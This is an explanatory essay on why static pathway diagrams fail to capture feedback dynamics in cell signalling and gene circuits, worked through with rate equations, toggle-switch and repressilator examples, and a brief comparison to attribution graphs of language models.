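# Why static wiring diagrams fail to convey the dynamics of feedback networks

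## What does a wiring diagram record, and what does it leave out?

In cell biology, a wiring diagram, or pathway diagram, is a drawing of molecules with arrows showing which ones act on which. Biologists usually use one to explain how a cell senses a hormone, commits to dividing, or kills itself when damaged. Systems biology, which studies such networks as wholes and mostly with mathematics, grew up partly around the complaint that the drawing is not enough. The diagram leaves out the dynamics, meaning how the amounts of the molecules change over time. It doesn't show whether they settle at some level, jump between two levels, rise and fall indefinitely, or respond to a signal and then drift back to where they were.

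Kitano (2002), in *Systems Biology*, compared the diagram to a "static roadmap" used by someone who wants to understand the traffic. He still considered the diagram a necessary first step. He cited researchers who had predicted, from the structure of the metabolic network alone, how the bacterium *Escherichia coli* switches pathways when its food changes, and an experiment confirmed the prediction. Tyson, Chen and Novak (2003), in *Sniffers, buzzers, toggles and blinkers*, were more critical. They wrote that biologists often explain control systems with diagrams and informal argument, and that "such cartoons lack the precision" needed for a reliable understanding.

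The limits of wiring diagrams matter to anyone who explains a mechanism by drawing it. If two systems have the same diagram but behave differently, the diagram must leave out something that affects their behavior, so it can't fully explain either system, even if it is correct and feels like an explanation. The same problem now concerns people outside biology, because researchers who study AI language models draw graphs of how a model arrives at its next word.

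### Nodes, arrows and signs

A node stands for a kind of molecule, such as a gene, protein or metabolite, or for one form of a molecule, such as a protein with a phosphate group attached. A pointed arrow from X to Y means that X raises the amount or activity of Y, and a line ending in a bar means that X lowers it. Tyson and Novák (2010), in *Functional Motifs in Biochemical Reaction Networks*, write the same information as a table of signs, with a plus, minus or zero for each molecule's effect on itself and on every other molecule. Two molecules allow 81 such tables and three allow 19,683, though many are the same network with the names swapped. This pattern of connections and signs, without strengths or speeds, is the network's topology.

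A plus sign can stand for quite different chemical processes. X may activate Y by speeding up its synthesis, slowing its destruction, binding to it so that the two work as a pair, or altering it chemically. Tyson and Novák's example network uses an arrow to show that proteins called Smads activate the protein p15, which they do by having the cell make more of it. It also uses an arrow to show that the enzyme Mek activates the protein Erk, which it does by attaching phosphate to existing copies.

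Textbooks make the ambiguity of arrows worse. Wright, Cardenas and colleagues (2018), in *Arrows in Biology*, examined the 1,214 figures of an introductory biology textbook and found arrows in 632 of them (52%), standing for many different things. Biologists can remedy the ambiguity with a standard called the Systems Biology Graphical Notation (SBGN). *Promoting Coordinated Development of Community-Based Information Standards for Modeling in Biology* explains that it has separate drawing languages for chemical processes and for bare influences. In the process language, production, consumption, catalysis and inhibition each have their own symbol. These symbols show what kind of relationship an arrow represents, but not how large the effect is. In the definitions listed in *Translation of SBGN maps*, a stimulation arrow means only that the flux of a process is "positively affected".

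Even a wiring diagram with every arrow correct omits the amounts of the molecules and the rates at which the cell makes, alters and destroys them. It also omits the shape of each response, that is, whether doubling the input doubles the output, barely changes it, or raises it from near zero to near its maximum. It shows neither delays nor starting conditions. Starting conditions matter whenever a network has more than one stable steady state.

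A wiring diagram can also omit intermediate steps. Cell biologists usually draw p53, a protein that responds to DNA damage, and Mdm2, a protein that causes p53 to be destroyed, as a loop of two arrows. Tyson and Novák caution that the real loop may be longer, because the cell has to copy a gene, build a protein from the copy and move molecules between the nucleus and the rest of the cell. Few diagrams show the step in which an enzyme binds its target, which forms a third species. While bound, the enzyme can't act on other molecules, so a target can affect the enzyme that modifies it. *A Hidden Feedback in Signaling Cascades Is Revealed* is named for this kind of effect.

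### One arrow as a rate equation

Take the smallest possible diagram, a signal S with an arrow to a response R. Tyson and colleagues let S be the concentration of a messenger RNA, the working copy of a gene, and R the concentration of the protein that the cell builds from it. Their rate equation, an equation for how fast R changes given the present values of everything, is

dR/dt = k₀ + k₁S − k₂R

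The cell makes R at a background rate k₀, makes more in proportion to the signal, and destroys R in proportion to how much there is. The background rate and the two constants of proportionality are parameters, numbers that stay fixed while the system runs. The wiring diagram shows only an arrow, leaving out all three parameters and both assumptions of proportionality.

A steady state is a value at which nothing changes. Setting dR/dt to zero gives

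R at steady state = (k₀ + k₁S) / k₂

which is a straight line in S. This steady state is also stable, meaning that small disturbances die away. If R is too high, destruction outruns synthesis and R falls; if it is too low, the opposite happens. The equation is simple enough to solve outright, and the gap between R and its steady state shrinks by the factor e^(−k₂t) after a time t. The final level therefore depends on the ratios k₀/k₂ and k₁/k₂, while the speed of approach depends on k₂ alone. Multiply all three parameters by ten and the line stays exactly where it was, but R reaches it ten times sooner.

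A plot of steady response against signal is the natural addition to a wiring diagram, but it still contains no times. Sontag (2025), in *Dynamic response phenotypes and model discrimination in systems and synthetic biology*, argues that many biological systems carry out their function mainly in the transient part of a response, such as an overshoot, and that steady-state curves capture that part poorly.

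Now let the signal act on a protein that the cell already has. A kinase, an enzyme that attaches phosphate, turns R into its active form RP, and a phosphatase takes the phosphate off again. The total, R_T, is constant. If both reactions run in proportion to the material available, then

dRP/dt = k₁S(R_T − RP) − k₂RP

RP at steady state = R_T · S / (k₂/k₁ + S)

The response now saturates. As the signal grows, less unmodified protein remains for it to act on, so each further increase activates less additional protein. Half of the protein is active when the signal S equals k₂/k₁. 10% is active at a ninth of that signal and 90% at nine times that signal, so going from 10% to 90% active requires an 81-fold increase in S.

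The steep response comes from the same cycle, with the same kinase and the same phosphatase. Tyson and colleagues change only the rate laws, from simple proportion to the Michaelis–Menten form that biochemists use for enzymes:

dRP/dt = k₁S(R_T − RP) / (Km₁ + R_T − RP) − k₂RP / (Km₂ + RP)

Each Km is the amount of material at which an enzyme works at half its top speed. Far below its Km, an enzyme speeds up in proportion to what it has to work on. Far above, it is saturated: it is already working flat out, and extra material makes no difference. Tyson and colleagues set both Km values to 0.05, with the total protein and the two k's at 1. Solving the three equations with their parameters gives these steady states:

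| Signal S | Linear (amount of R) | Saturating (active share) | Steep (active share) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.102 | 0.333 | 0.045 |
| 1 | 0.202 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 2 | 0.402 | 0.667 | 0.955 |
| 4 | 0.802 | 0.800 | 0.984 |

The two right-hand columns correspond to the same wiring diagram. Their outputs are the same at a signal of 1, so an experimenter who measured only there could not tell them apart. As the signal rises from 0.5 to 2, the saturating version doubles its output, while the steep version goes from almost entirely off to almost entirely on.

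### Why the steep response needs two saturated enzymes

Goldbeter and Koshland (1981), in *An amplified sensitivity arising from covalent modification in biological systems*, explained the steepness of the response. Suppose that both enzymes are saturated, meaning that they have far more protein than they can process. The kinase then runs at its top speed V₁ and the phosphatase at its top speed V₂, whatever the amounts of the two forms, so the net rate is V₁ − V₂. If V₁ is even slightly larger, active protein keeps accumulating until the inactive form is too scarce to keep the kinase saturated. By then nearly all of the protein is active. If V₁ is slightly smaller, the same thing happens in reverse. Without saturation, the phosphatase speeds up as soon as the amount of active protein rises, so the system settles after a modest change.

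They also put a number on it. Let K₁ and K₂ be the two Km values divided by the total amount of protein. The factor by which V₁/V₂ must change to carry the active share from 10% to 90% is

81 × (K₁ + 0.1)(K₂ + 0.1) / [(K₁ + 0.9)(K₂ + 0.9)]

When both constants are large, the factor is 81, as in the saturating case. When both are 0.05, it is about 2. If one enzyme has a constant of 0.05 and the other is far from saturation, the formula gives about 13, so the response is steeper than in the saturating case but still too gradual to be much of a switch. Biochemists often express steepness as a Hill coefficient n, for which the same factor is 81^(1/n). Haemoglobin, the oxygen carrier in blood, has an n of 2.9. The cycle with both constants at 0.05 has an effective n of about 6, and Goldbeter and Koshland remark that values above 4 are very rare among proteins whose steepness comes from cooperation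 between binding sites.

The result depends on the amounts of enzyme and target, which the drawing omits. If each enzyme is no more than a tenth as abundant as its target, the curve hardly changes. When the enzymes are as abundant as the target, much of the steepness disappears, and enzymes in living cells do not always seem scarce enough to prevent this. *Ultrasensitive response motifs* reports that the first experimental evidence for the steepness came from isocitrate dehydrogenase, a metabolic enzyme that phosphate switches off, in a test-tube system purified from *E. coli*.

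Saturation can also produce a delay. Goldbeter and Koshland calculated what happens when V₁/V₂ rises slowly, with a half-time of 70 seconds, in a cycle whose constants are both 0.01. When the ratio rose from 0.5 to 1.2, the active share stayed low for a while and then increased sharply. There was no sharp increase when the ratio rose only to 0.8. Their steady-state equation gives final active shares of about 95% and 4%, respectively. The diagram alone gives no reason to expect either the delay or the threshold.

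### Feedback, stability and bifurcation

Although the steep response is abrupt, Tyson and colleagues still call it graded and reversible. They compare it to a buzzer, which sounds only when pressed hard enough and stops when the pressure drops back below that same level. In most of their examples, a response needs feedback to stay on after the signal has gone, or to keep cycling under a constant signal.

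A feedback loop is a chain of influences that returns to its start. It is positive if it reinforces a change and negative if it opposes one. The loop's sign is the product of the signs of its links, so two proteins that inhibit each other form a positive loop. A rise in one lowers the other, which lets the first rise further.

Feedback can also create unstable steady states, like a ball balanced on top of a hill. Production and removal cancel exactly, but even the slightest disturbance grows instead of dying away. An experimenter will rarely find a cell in such a state, yet it can mark the boundary between settling at a low level and settling at a high one.

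Small changes in a parameter usually have small effects. If the signal increases slightly and is then held constant, for example, the steady state shifts slightly. At certain parameter values, however, the kind of behaviour changes. A stable steady state may vanish, or it may lose its stability and give way to oscillation. A parameter value where this happens is called a bifurcation.

The topology of a wiring diagram fixes which quantities appear in each rate equation and whether each one raises or lowers the rate. Many systems of equations share the same topology but differ in their parameters and the shapes of their rate functions. The diagram may well be enough to predict what kind of behaviour to expect, unless there is a bifurcation within this family of systems, in which case the same diagram covers systems that behave in qualitatively different ways.

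### Lazebnik's radio

In *Can a biologist fix a radio?*, the best-known statement of the complaint against static wiring diagrams, Lazebnik (2002) imagined biologists trying to repair a broken transistor radio. It had about a hundred parts, roughly as many as a fairly complex signalling pathway has molecules. The biologists buy many identical working radios, sort the parts by shape and colour, and remove them one at a time to see which losses stop the music. Eventually they catalogue every component and connection. This may be enough to repair the radio if a part has burnt out. But the radio also has tunable parts, and when several of those are out of adjustment, the fault doesn't show in how the parts look or how they connect.

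An engineer could fix a broken radio that a biologist could not, and Lazebnik thought the difference lay in language. A circuit diagram uses standard symbols, so any engineer reads it the same way, and it gives the key value of each component, such as the capacitance of a capacitor. He asked biologists for a notation with both properties. Several formal notations had already been proposed, but he thought their value was limited because they were not quantitative.

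His criticism applied only to some diagrams. A circuit diagram is as static as a pathway diagram, but engineers can calculate from it because it includes the values and they already know the law that each component obeys. They still have to do the calculation. He also did not show that biological diagrams fail in this way. In the essay, he did not model a pathway or show that a published diagram led to a wrong prediction, and he granted that the metaphor might exaggerate the limits of a purely experimental approach. The radio was not repaired either. He had lost its circuit diagram, and the one he printed is for a different device.

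Jonas and Kording have since tried the idea on real hardware, as *Can a plant biologist fix a thermostat?* describes. They applied the standard methods of neuroscience to a microprocessor, whose workings engineers understand completely, and found that the methods fell short of explaining it. Kamoun (2017), in *Can a biologist fix a smartphone?*, objected that biologists can now edit a genome much as a programmer edits code, and can change what an organism does without any deep understanding of its complexity. His argument seems right about some interventions, but it bears less on prediction, because a successful edit does not show how the network will behave under untested conditions.

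### Diagrams of a language model

A language model is a program that continues text. It splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a long list of numbers. These lists pass through a stack of layers, and each layer brings in information from earlier positions in the text and recalculates the numbers. One run from input to output, called a forward pass, ends with a score for every token that might come next. Researchers look within the numbers for features, which are directions that tend to stand for one recognizable thing, such as a particular city. An attribution graph shows how much each active feature contributed to other features and to the output on one prompt. *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (2026) lists the graph's nodes as the tokens of the prompt, the features active at particular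 layers and positions, and the candidate next tokens. The arrows carry numerical weights, which most pathway diagrams lack, but these weights apply only to that prompt. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes holding the model's nonlinear steps at the values they took on the prompt. According to *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026), the more readable stand-in model used to compute the graph matches the original only on that input. The version people finally read is simpler still, because someone has merged related features into groups. In *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) used a language model for this slow work, and it labelled 1,000 graphs built from Wikipedia prompts.

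## How can one feedback diagram give a steady level, a switch or an oscillation?

With a single arrow, changing the parameters made the response steeper or shallower, and faster or slower, but each signal had one steady state, which was stable. When arrows form a loop, the parameters can also change the number of steady states and whether any of them are stable. Two small gene circuits show both effects, using algebra that can be done by hand.

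### Two genes that repress each other

Gene X codes for a protein that blocks gene Y, and gene Y codes for a protein that blocks gene X. The diagram is two blunt-ended lines. Biologists learned the importance of this arrangement between the 1960s and the 1980s from the virus lambda, as *Bifurcations and multistability in inducible three-gene toggle switch networks* (2025) recounts. If x and y are the concentrations of the two proteins, a standard model is

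dx/dt = a/(1 + yⁿ) − x

dy/dt = a/(1 + xⁿ) − y

The first term is production and the second is removal. The parameter a is the strength of the genes, the level each protein would reach without any repressor. The Hill coefficient n measures how sharply production falls as the repressor builds up. Time is in units of the proteins' average lifetime and concentration in units of the amount of repressor that halves production, leaving only two parameters.

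When n = 1, making the genes stronger only raises the steady level that both proteins share, however large a becomes. At a steady state, x(1 + y) = a and y(1 + x) = a. Subtracting one equation from the other gives x = y, so x² + x = a, which has one positive solution. Both proteins settle at 1 when a = 2 and at 4 when a = 20.

With n = 2 the conditions are x(1 + y²) = a and y(1 + x²) = a. Their difference factors into

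(x − y)(1 − xy) = 0

so either x = y, as before, or xy = 1. If xy = 1, then x + y = a, and x and y are the two solutions of z² − az + 1 = 0:

z = (a ± √(a² − 4)) / 2

The square root is real only if a is at least 2. Up to that value, the shared level is the only steady state. At a = 4, the shared level, now 1.38, is still a steady state, but there are two more. One has x at about 3.73 and y at 0.27, and the other has these values swapped.

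If y adjusts quickly, comparing the production of x with its removal at a = 4 shows where a cell would end up. When x is 0.1, production is 0.24, so x rises. When x is 1, production is only 0.80, so x falls. At 2, production is 2.44 and x rises again, and at 4.5 it is 3.86 and x falls. So x moves towards 0.27 or 3.73 and away from 1.38. The network is bistable, with two stable steady states under the same conditions. A graph of the two rates against x is called a rate-balance plot. The curves cross at the steady states, and elsewhere x rises where the production curve is higher and falls where the removal curve is higher. The assumption that y is quick affects how long x takes to approach a steady state, but not which steady states are stable.

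A phase plane does not need that assumption. It plots x against y, so each point is a complete state of the network. One curve, the x nullcline, marks the states at which x is momentarily not changing, and the y nullcline does the same for y. The steady states lie where the nullclines cross, which happens once for n = 1 and three times for n = 2 and a = 4. In the second case, the diagonal x = y separates the two outcomes by symmetry. Of two cells with the same genes, wiring and parameters, one that starts at x = 1.5 and y = 1.4 ends with X high and Y low, while one that starts at x = 1.4 and y = 1.5 ends with Y high and X low.

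The genes must also be fairly well matched in strength. *Sticky switches*, a chapter of biocircuits' online textbook on genetic circuits, gives an example with strengths of 10 and 1.5 and a Hill coefficient of 5. Repression is much sharper than in the example above, yet there is only one steady state, because the stronger gene ends up repressing the weaker one whatever the starting levels. For more detailed models, it can be hard to find exactly where the second stable state appears. *Complete mathematical characterization of two simple toggle-switch biological systems* (2023) gave the first explicit formula for that boundary in two models built from chemical reactions.

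### Hysteresis

A real cell would usually receive a signal that acts on one gene and not the other. Suppose that the signal S is the strength of gene X, and that gene Y stays at 4, with n = 2 throughout. Setting both rates to zero gives the signal needed to hold X at any chosen level:

S = x(1 + 16/(1 + x²)²)

Now raise the signal slowly from a low value, giving the proteins time to settle at each step, and then lower it again.

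| Signal S | x while the signal rises | x while the signal falls |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| 3 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| 4 | 0.27 | 3.73 |
| 5 | 0.38 | 4.87 |
| 6 | 5.93 | 5.93 |

As the signal rises, x increases slowly to 0.62, then jumps to about 5.7 when the signal passes 5.80. As the signal falls, x stays high until the signal reaches 3.23, where x drops from 2.26 to 0.21. Switching on and off at different signal strengths is called hysteresis. Between the two thresholds, the signal alone does not determine the response, so an experimenter would also have to know the cell's history.

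The steady states form an S-shaped curve when plotted against the signal. The top and bottom stretches are stable, and the middle stretch, which slopes backwards, is unstable. At each threshold a stable state meets the unstable one and both disappear. Mathematicians call this a saddle-node bifurcation, and they call the plot a bifurcation diagram. Tyson and colleagues point out that experimenters call the same plot a signal-response curve, although an experiment normally traces only the stable parts. The steep enzyme cycle of Goldbeter and Koshland, by contrast, has no hysteresis.

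If the lower threshold lies below zero signal, removing the signal can't switch the network off. Tyson and colleagues call this a one-way switch and suggest it for processes with a point of no return. Other changes can still reset such a network. *Sticky switches*, from biocircuits, uses an even smaller diagram, a single gene with an arrow to itself, with parameters that let the protein stay at either zero or about 9.7. Speeding up protein removal by a factor of 2.5, as might happen if the cells began dividing faster, leaves zero as the only steady state. When removal slows down again, the upper state reappears, but the protein stays at zero. With a Hill coefficient of 1, the same gene has only one stable level and no memory.

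None of this depends on the particular formula for repression. Tyson and Novák modelled a pair of proteins that switch each other off by chemical modification, using exponential functions instead of Hill functions. At a steepness of 7 on their scale, the pair was bistable for signals between 0.08 and 0.46. As Tyson and Novák reduced the steepness, these two thresholds moved closer together and met at about 5. Below that steepness, the pair had one steady state at every signal.

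### Three genes in a ring

Add a third gene, so that each protein represses the next gene and the third represses the first:

dx₁/dt = a/(1 + x₃ⁿ) − x₁

dx₂/dt = a/(1 + x₁ⁿ) − x₂

dx₃/dt = a/(1 + x₂ⁿ) − x₃

Three repressions make a negative loop. At a steady state all three levels are equal, with x(1 + xⁿ) = a. The left side always increases with x, so there is exactly one steady state for any parameter values. The loop therefore can't act as a switch. The remaining question is whether the steady state is stable.

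biocircuits' *Technical Appendix 10b* answers this by linearization, which means replacing each curved relationship by its tangent at the steady state. Let g be the steepness of the repression there, that is, how much production falls for a small unit rise in the repressor. Differentiating a/(1 + xⁿ) and substituting a = x(1 + xⁿ) gives

g = n·xⁿ / (1 + xⁿ)

The Jacobian is the table of all such slopes near one state. For the ring it is

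| Effect of a small rise in | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| on dx₁/dt | −1 | 0 | −g |
| on dx₂/dt | −g | −1 | 0 |
| on dx₃/dt | 0 | −g | −1 |

Small disturbances are mixtures of patterns that grow or shrink as e^(λt). The possible values of λ, the eigenvalues of the table, satisfy

(1 + λ)³ = −g³

The three solutions are λ = −1 − g and λ = −1 + g/2 ± (√3/2)g·i. The first is always negative. The other two are complex, so the levels circle around the steady state. The sign of their real part, g/2 − 1, determines whether the circles shrink or grow, so the steady state is stable when g is below 2 and unstable when g is above 2.

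For any finite x, g is smaller than n. With n = 2, g never reaches 2, so the ring settles down no matter how strong the genes are. With n = 3, g reaches 2 when x³ = 2, which gives x = 1.26 and a = 1.26 × 3, or about 3.78. The value of a needed for g to reach 2 falls quickly as n rises, from about 87 at n = 2.1 to 8.7 at n = 2.5 and 2 at n = 4.

Above the threshold, the circles grow until the flattening of the repression curve stops their growth, and the ring settles into a cycle of fixed size, called a limit cycle. Under constant conditions, the proteins then peak one after another indefinitely. If something pushes the levels away from the cycle, they return to it. A parameter value at which a steady state gives way to oscillation like this is a Hopf bifurcation. Linearization shows where the steady state becomes unstable, but not how large the swings are far above that point, so biocircuits'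 *Blinking bacteria* finds them by solving the equations numerically.

### Putting the messenger RNA back

The model so far has each gene making its protein directly, with no messenger RNA in between. Biologists rarely draw the RNA step. Modellers often drop it too; the lecture notes on the ring from MIT OpenCourseWare ignore it to get from six equations down to three. With it included, and with RNA and protein decaying at the same rate, each gene has two equations:

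dmᵢ/dt = a/(1 + xᵢ₋₁ⁿ) − mᵢ

dxᵢ/dt = mᵢ − xᵢ

where the repressor of gene 1 is again x₃. The steady levels are exactly the same as before, because m and x are equal at a steady state. The stability is different. The eigenvalues now satisfy (1 + λ)⁶ = −g³, and the largest real part among them is (√3/2)√g − 1, which is positive once g exceeds 4/3.

At n = 2, g reaches 4/3 when x² = 2, which gives a = 3√2, or about 4.24. A ring that could not oscillate at any gene strength now oscillates at a modest one, although its wiring diagram is the same.

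Equal decay rates are the most favourable case. If the protein lasts r times as long as the RNA, the condition in *Blinking bacteria* amounts, for g below 2, to

3g²/(4 − 2g) > (√r + 1/√r)²

The right side is the same for r and 1/r, so it doesn't matter which of the two lasts longer. For n = 2, the condition works out as follows.

| Protein lifetime ÷ RNA lifetime | g must exceed | a must exceed (n = 2) |
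|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.33 | 4.24 |
| 10 | 1.66 | 12.9 |
| 100 | 1.94 | 213 |
| RNA step ignored | 2 | no value is enough |

Leaving out the RNA is a reasonable simplification when the RNA turns over much faster than the protein. It is also fairly harmless when n is well above 2, since the ring can then oscillate with or without the RNA. It is a bad simplification when n is close to 2 and the RNA and protein have similar lifetimes.

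### Why two components are not enough

Delay explains the limits of 2 and 4/3. A rhythm keeps itself going only if a swing that travels round the loop comes back in time with itself and at full size. A negative loop turns the swing upside down, so the steps along the way must delay it by another half cycle to bring it back into line. A molecule that builds up and decays at a constant rate always delays the swing by less than a quarter of a cycle, and the longer the delay, the more the swing shrinks.

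Without the RNA, the loop has three equal steps, and each must delay the signal by a sixth of a cycle. A step with that delay passes on half of the swing, so each repression must double it, which means g must be 2. With the RNA included, there are six steps, and each needs to add a delay of only a twelfth of a cycle and passes on about 87% of the swing. The six steps together shrink the swing to 27/64 of its size, so each of the three repressions needs a g of only 4/3 to restore it. The extra steps also slow the oscillation. At the Hopf bifurcation, the period is about 3.6 protein lifetimes without the RNA and 10.9 with it.

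Two steps that each delay the signal by less than a quarter of a cycle can't add up to a delay of half a cycle. Take a loop in which X activates R and R inhibits X, with a slope of size g on each link and equal removal rates. Its eigenvalues are −1 ± g·i. A larger g makes the levels swing faster, but the real part stays at −1, so every disturbance dies away. Even at g = 10, each swing is only about half the size of the last. Tyson and colleagues state the general rule that such a loop can give damped oscillations but not sustained ones. This holds when neither component boosts itself and the drawing leaves out no steps, so it may not apply to p53 and Mdm2, whose loop has undrawn steps.

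The positive loop of two repressors needs no delay. A disturbance returns with the same sign and grows if the feedback outpaces removal, so the shared level becomes unstable as soon as g exceeds 1. At n = 2, this happens at x = 1 and a = 2, which agrees with the algebra above. Similarly, in Tyson and Novák's equations, the three-component negative loop needs a steepness of at least about 8 to oscillate, while the switch needs about 5, though the other parameters are set differently.

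### Switches that turn themselves on and off

A network with both kinds of loop can oscillate in another way. Take the two-gene switch with its thresholds at 3.23 and 5.80, and let protein X slowly reduce its own signal:

dS/dt = ε(c − x)

where ε is a small number, so that the signal changes much more slowly than the proteins, and c is the level of X at which the signal stops changing. Set c to 1.4. While x is low, the signal climbs. At 5.80 x jumps to a high level, and the signal starts to fall. At 3.23 x drops back, and the signal climbs again. The positive loop supplies two states, and the slow negative loop pushes the network from one to the other. Oscillators of this kind, with slow drifts and sudden jumps, are called relaxation oscillators; Tyson and colleagues use the name hysteresis oscillator.

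Whether any of this happens depends on c, because the network's steady state is at x = c. When c is 1.4, that point lies on the unstable middle stretch of the S-shaped curve, so the network cannot rest there. When c is 3, it lies on the upper stretch, and the network settles at a high level. When c is 0.4, the network settles at a low level. The wiring diagram looks the same in all three cases, but a phase plane of S against x shows the difference, because the line x = c crosses the S-shaped curve at a different place in each.

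Tyson and colleagues describe two common designs for an oscillator. In one, a protein promotes its own production and also that of an inhibitor, which later brings the protein's level down. In the other, a protein speeds up its own formation from a raw material until the material runs out, and the cycle repeats once the supply has built up again. In their example of the second design, the rhythm appears at full size as soon as the signal crosses a threshold, and when the signal moves back, the rhythm continues until somewhat past that threshold. Their three-step negative loop starts with very small swings that grow as the signal moves further from the threshold. A cell that needed a strong rhythm immediately would do better with an oscillator that starts abruptly.

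However, adding a positive loop does not always help a rhythm. Tyson and Novák started from a three-component negative loop and added a link that created a small positive loop inside it. As they strengthened the link, the swings became larger, slower and spikier. At one signal level, the rhythm began when the link's strength passed 0.28. The period grew without bound as the strength approached 0.70, and beyond that the network came to rest. Adding a small negative loop inside the larger one narrowed the range of signals that gave a rhythm, and at a strength of about 0.45 it abolished the rhythm altogether.

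### The toggle switch

In January 2000, two groups reported building both circuits in living *E. coli*. François Jacob and Jacques Monod had argued in 1961 that the known parts of bacterial gene control could form many kinds of circuits. Almost 40 years later, McAdams and Arkin (2000), commenting on the two papers, wrote that the engineering was still in its infancy.

Gardner, Cantor and Collins (2000), in *Construction of a genetic toggle switch in Escherichia coli*, used the two-gene equations with a separate strength and Hill coefficient for each gene. From the phase plane they concluded that the switch needed at least one repressor with a Hill coefficient above 1, and that the two production rates had to be balanced. Raising either the strengths or the Hill coefficients widened the range over which the switch would work. They put the genes on a plasmid, a small ring of DNA that bacteria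 copy along with their own, and tuned the production rates by swapping ribosome binding sites, the short sequences that control how readily a cell builds protein from a message. A green fluorescent protein lit up in one of the two states.

They built six versions. Four paired the repressor LacI with a heat-sensitive repressor from the virus lambda, and two paired it with TetR. To test for memory, they grew the cells for six hours with IPTG, a chemical that disables LacI, and then for five hours without it. Five versions stayed bright. The sixth, pIKE105, went dark again, as did a control plasmid with no feedback. Heat, or a chemical that disables TetR, then turned the five working versions off, and they stayed off after the treatment ended. In a longer run, one version kept both its bright and its dark state for 22 hours.

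The pIKE105 plasmid is direct evidence that the diagram is not enough to predict a circuit's behavior. It failed, while pIKE107, which has the same arrangement of parts but differs in the strength of one ribosome binding site, worked. Gardner and colleagues thought pIKE105 probably failed because TetR is a less efficient repressor than the lambda one, so the repressor opposing it also had to be weaker, and in pIKE105 it was not weak enough. They did not test this explanation separately, but the equations predict this kind of failure when the genes are unbalanced.

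They also tested 13 concentrations of IPTG to look for the jump at the threshold. Brightness in the control rose smoothly with the dose, while in the toggle it stayed low up to about 40 micromolar and then jumped to the high level. Solving their equations with their published parameters puts the saddle-node bifurcation at about 39 micromolar. This match is weaker evidence for the model than it seems, because one of those parameters, the binding strength of IPTG, is given to five significant figures and looks more like a fitted value than an independent measurement. The same calculation puts the lower threshold below zero IPTG, which is consistent with the cells staying bright after the IPTG was gone.

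The jump was less sharp than the equations imply. Close to the threshold, some cells in the same culture were bright and others dark, because chance variation in gene expression made some switch before others. The switching times also differed greatly between the two directions, which the symmetrical wiring diagram does not show. Going from dark to bright took up to six hours, because the cells had to dilute the disabled LacI by growing, while going from bright to dark took 35 minutes or less, because heat destabilizes the lambda repressor immediately.

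### The repressilator

Michael Elowitz and Stanislas Leibler built the three-gene ring and named it the repressilator. LacI represses the gene for TetR, TetR represses the gene for the lambda repressor, and the lambda repressor represses the gene for LacI. None of the three is part of a natural biological clock. A second plasmid carried the gene for a fluorescent protein, controlled by TetR, so the cell would repeatedly brighten and dim if the clock worked.

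Elowitz and Leibler could not predict from their equations, which included the messenger RNA, whether the ring would oscillate, because they did not know most of the parameters inside the cell. They used the model to find out whether to raise or lower each one. In the model, strong genes, sharp repression, little leakage from a repressed gene, and similar lifetimes for protein and RNA favoured oscillation. They therefore chose strong promoters, the stretches of DNA where copying begins, that a repressor could also shut down tightly. Bacterial messenger RNA lasts about two minutes, whereas the lambda repressor has a half-life of over an hour. To bring the lifetimes closer together, they attached a short tag to each repressor that marks it for destruction. In earlier work, this tag had cut the lambda repressor's half-life to about four minutes.

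Their sample calculation used a Hill coefficient of 2 and proteins lasting five times as long as RNA. In the three-equation model, those choices rule out oscillation. With the RNA included and leakage ignored, the formula above shows that oscillation requires a to exceed about 7.4, and their other numbers give a value of about 216.

Elowitz and Leibler filmed single cells growing into small colonies and followed at least 100 lineages in each of three colonies. At least 40% of the cells in each film passed a statistical test for rhythmic brightness. That share depends on the test's cut-off, and biocircuits, which Elowitz co-wrote, describes clear oscillations in most cells. The average period was 160 minutes, with a standard deviation of 40. The cells divided every 50 to 70 minutes, so one oscillation usually outlasted the cell in which it began, and daughter cells inherited its phase. The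 daughters then fell out of step, with a half-time of about 95 minutes. The rhythm was plainly irregular. A simulation in which molecules reacted one at a time and at random produced similar irregularity, but Elowitz and Leibler could not show that random reactions caused it in the cells.

Later work, summarized in biocircuits, traced much of the irregularity to things that the drawing does not show. In 2016 Potvin-Trottier, Paulsson and colleagues followed single cells for many generations in a device that kept their surroundings constant, and found that the original repressilator does not stop oscillating. Much of the variation came from the separate plasmid that carried the fluorescent reporter. Moving the reporter onto the same plasmid as the ring made the rhythm steadier. But the separate plasmid had also helped. TetR binds DNA so tightly that the timing of each cycle can depend on when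 a cell loses its last few copies of the protein, and the spare binding sites on the reporter plasmid bound some of those copies. Adding a plasmid full of such sites made the timing more regular.

They also removed the destruction tags, which Elowitz and Leibler had added to make oscillation more likely. The proteins now disappeared only as growing cells diluted them. The period lengthened to as much as 14 cell divisions, and the oscillator became so regular that it would take on average 180 divisions to drift by half a period.

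## Why can the arrows not show whether a cell adapts?

Many sensory systems respond to a change in a signal and then return to their earlier level of activity while the new signal persists. Someone who walks into a room notices its smell but soon stops noticing it, even though the smell is still there. This is called adaptation, and it is perfect if the steady output is exactly the same at every constant signal. *Evolutionary Stability of Small Molecular Regulatory Networks That Exhibit Near-Perfect Adaptation* (2023) suggests that perfect adaptation may be extremely rare, and that coming close may be good enough for a living cell. Unlike a switch, an adapting network needs only one stable steady state, but the output at that state must be nearly or exactly independent of the signal.

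### Adaptation by cancellation

Tyson and colleagues call an adapting network a sniffer, and their example has three arrows. The signal S raises both the response R and a second molecule X, and X speeds up the removal of R:

dR/dt = k₁S − k₂XR

dX/dt = k₃S − k₄X

At a steady state, X = k₃S/k₄. When this goes into the first equation, S appears in both the production and the removal of R, and cancels:

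R at steady state = k₁k₄ / (k₂k₃)

Tyson and colleagues set k₁ and k₂ to 2 and k₃ and k₄ to 1, so X settles at S and R settles at 1. When S steps from 1 to 2, production of R doubles immediately, but X is still at 1, so R rises. It peaks at 1.42 after about half a time unit, then falls back toward 1 as X approaches 2.

If the cell also makes X at a constant rate of 1, then dX/dt = 1 + S − X. X now settles at 1 + S, and R at S/(1 + S). The same step in S still produces a pulse, but R ends up a third higher than it started.

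| Time after the step | X | R | X with constant production | R with constant production |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 1.39 | 1.42 | 2.39 | 0.84 |
| 1 | 1.63 | 1.32 | 2.63 | 0.78 |
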